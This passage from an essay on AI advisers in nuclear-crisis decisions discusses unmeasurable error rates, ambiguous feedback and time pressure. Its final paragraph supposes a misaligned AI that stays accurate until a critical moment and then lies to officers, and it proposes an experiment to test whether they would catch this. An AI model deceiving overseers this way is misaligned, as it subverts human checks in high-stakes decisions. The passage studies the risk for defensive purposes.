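For the same reason, nobody could establish the error rates used in the warning arithmetic. Engineers can test a missile detector on real launches, but measuring an AI analyst's 2% false-alarm rate for hostile intentions to within one percentage point would require about 750 crises in which no attack came. If the true rate were 20% instead of 2%, a report in the severe crisis would raise the probability of an attack from 5% to 20%, not to 71%, and an official using the wrong rate would have no way to notice.

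Feedback would seldom correct an official's misjudgment of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI predicts that an adversary is about to attack, the government puts its forces on alert, and no attack follows. The prediction may have been wrong, or the alert may have deterred the attack. Supporters and critics of the AI could both claim to be right, and the next official would know no more about its accuracy.

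Time pressure in the experiments was also milder than it would be in a nuclear crisis. The aircraft task allowed seven or ten seconds for an easy judgment with nothing at stake. A president might have a few minutes for a hard one, after being woken, with advisers on a poor telephone line and the possibility that waiting would leave her unable to respond.

The experiments also differ from the worst case in that the researchers decided when the adviser would be wrong. In the aircraft task, it was wrong at random. A misaligned AI could choose when to mislead officers, and it would gain most by being right until then. To study that danger, researchers could give officers an adviser that is accurate for weeks and then lies once, in the most important exercise, when there is little evidence against the lie. They could then count how many officers still checked the other sensors.
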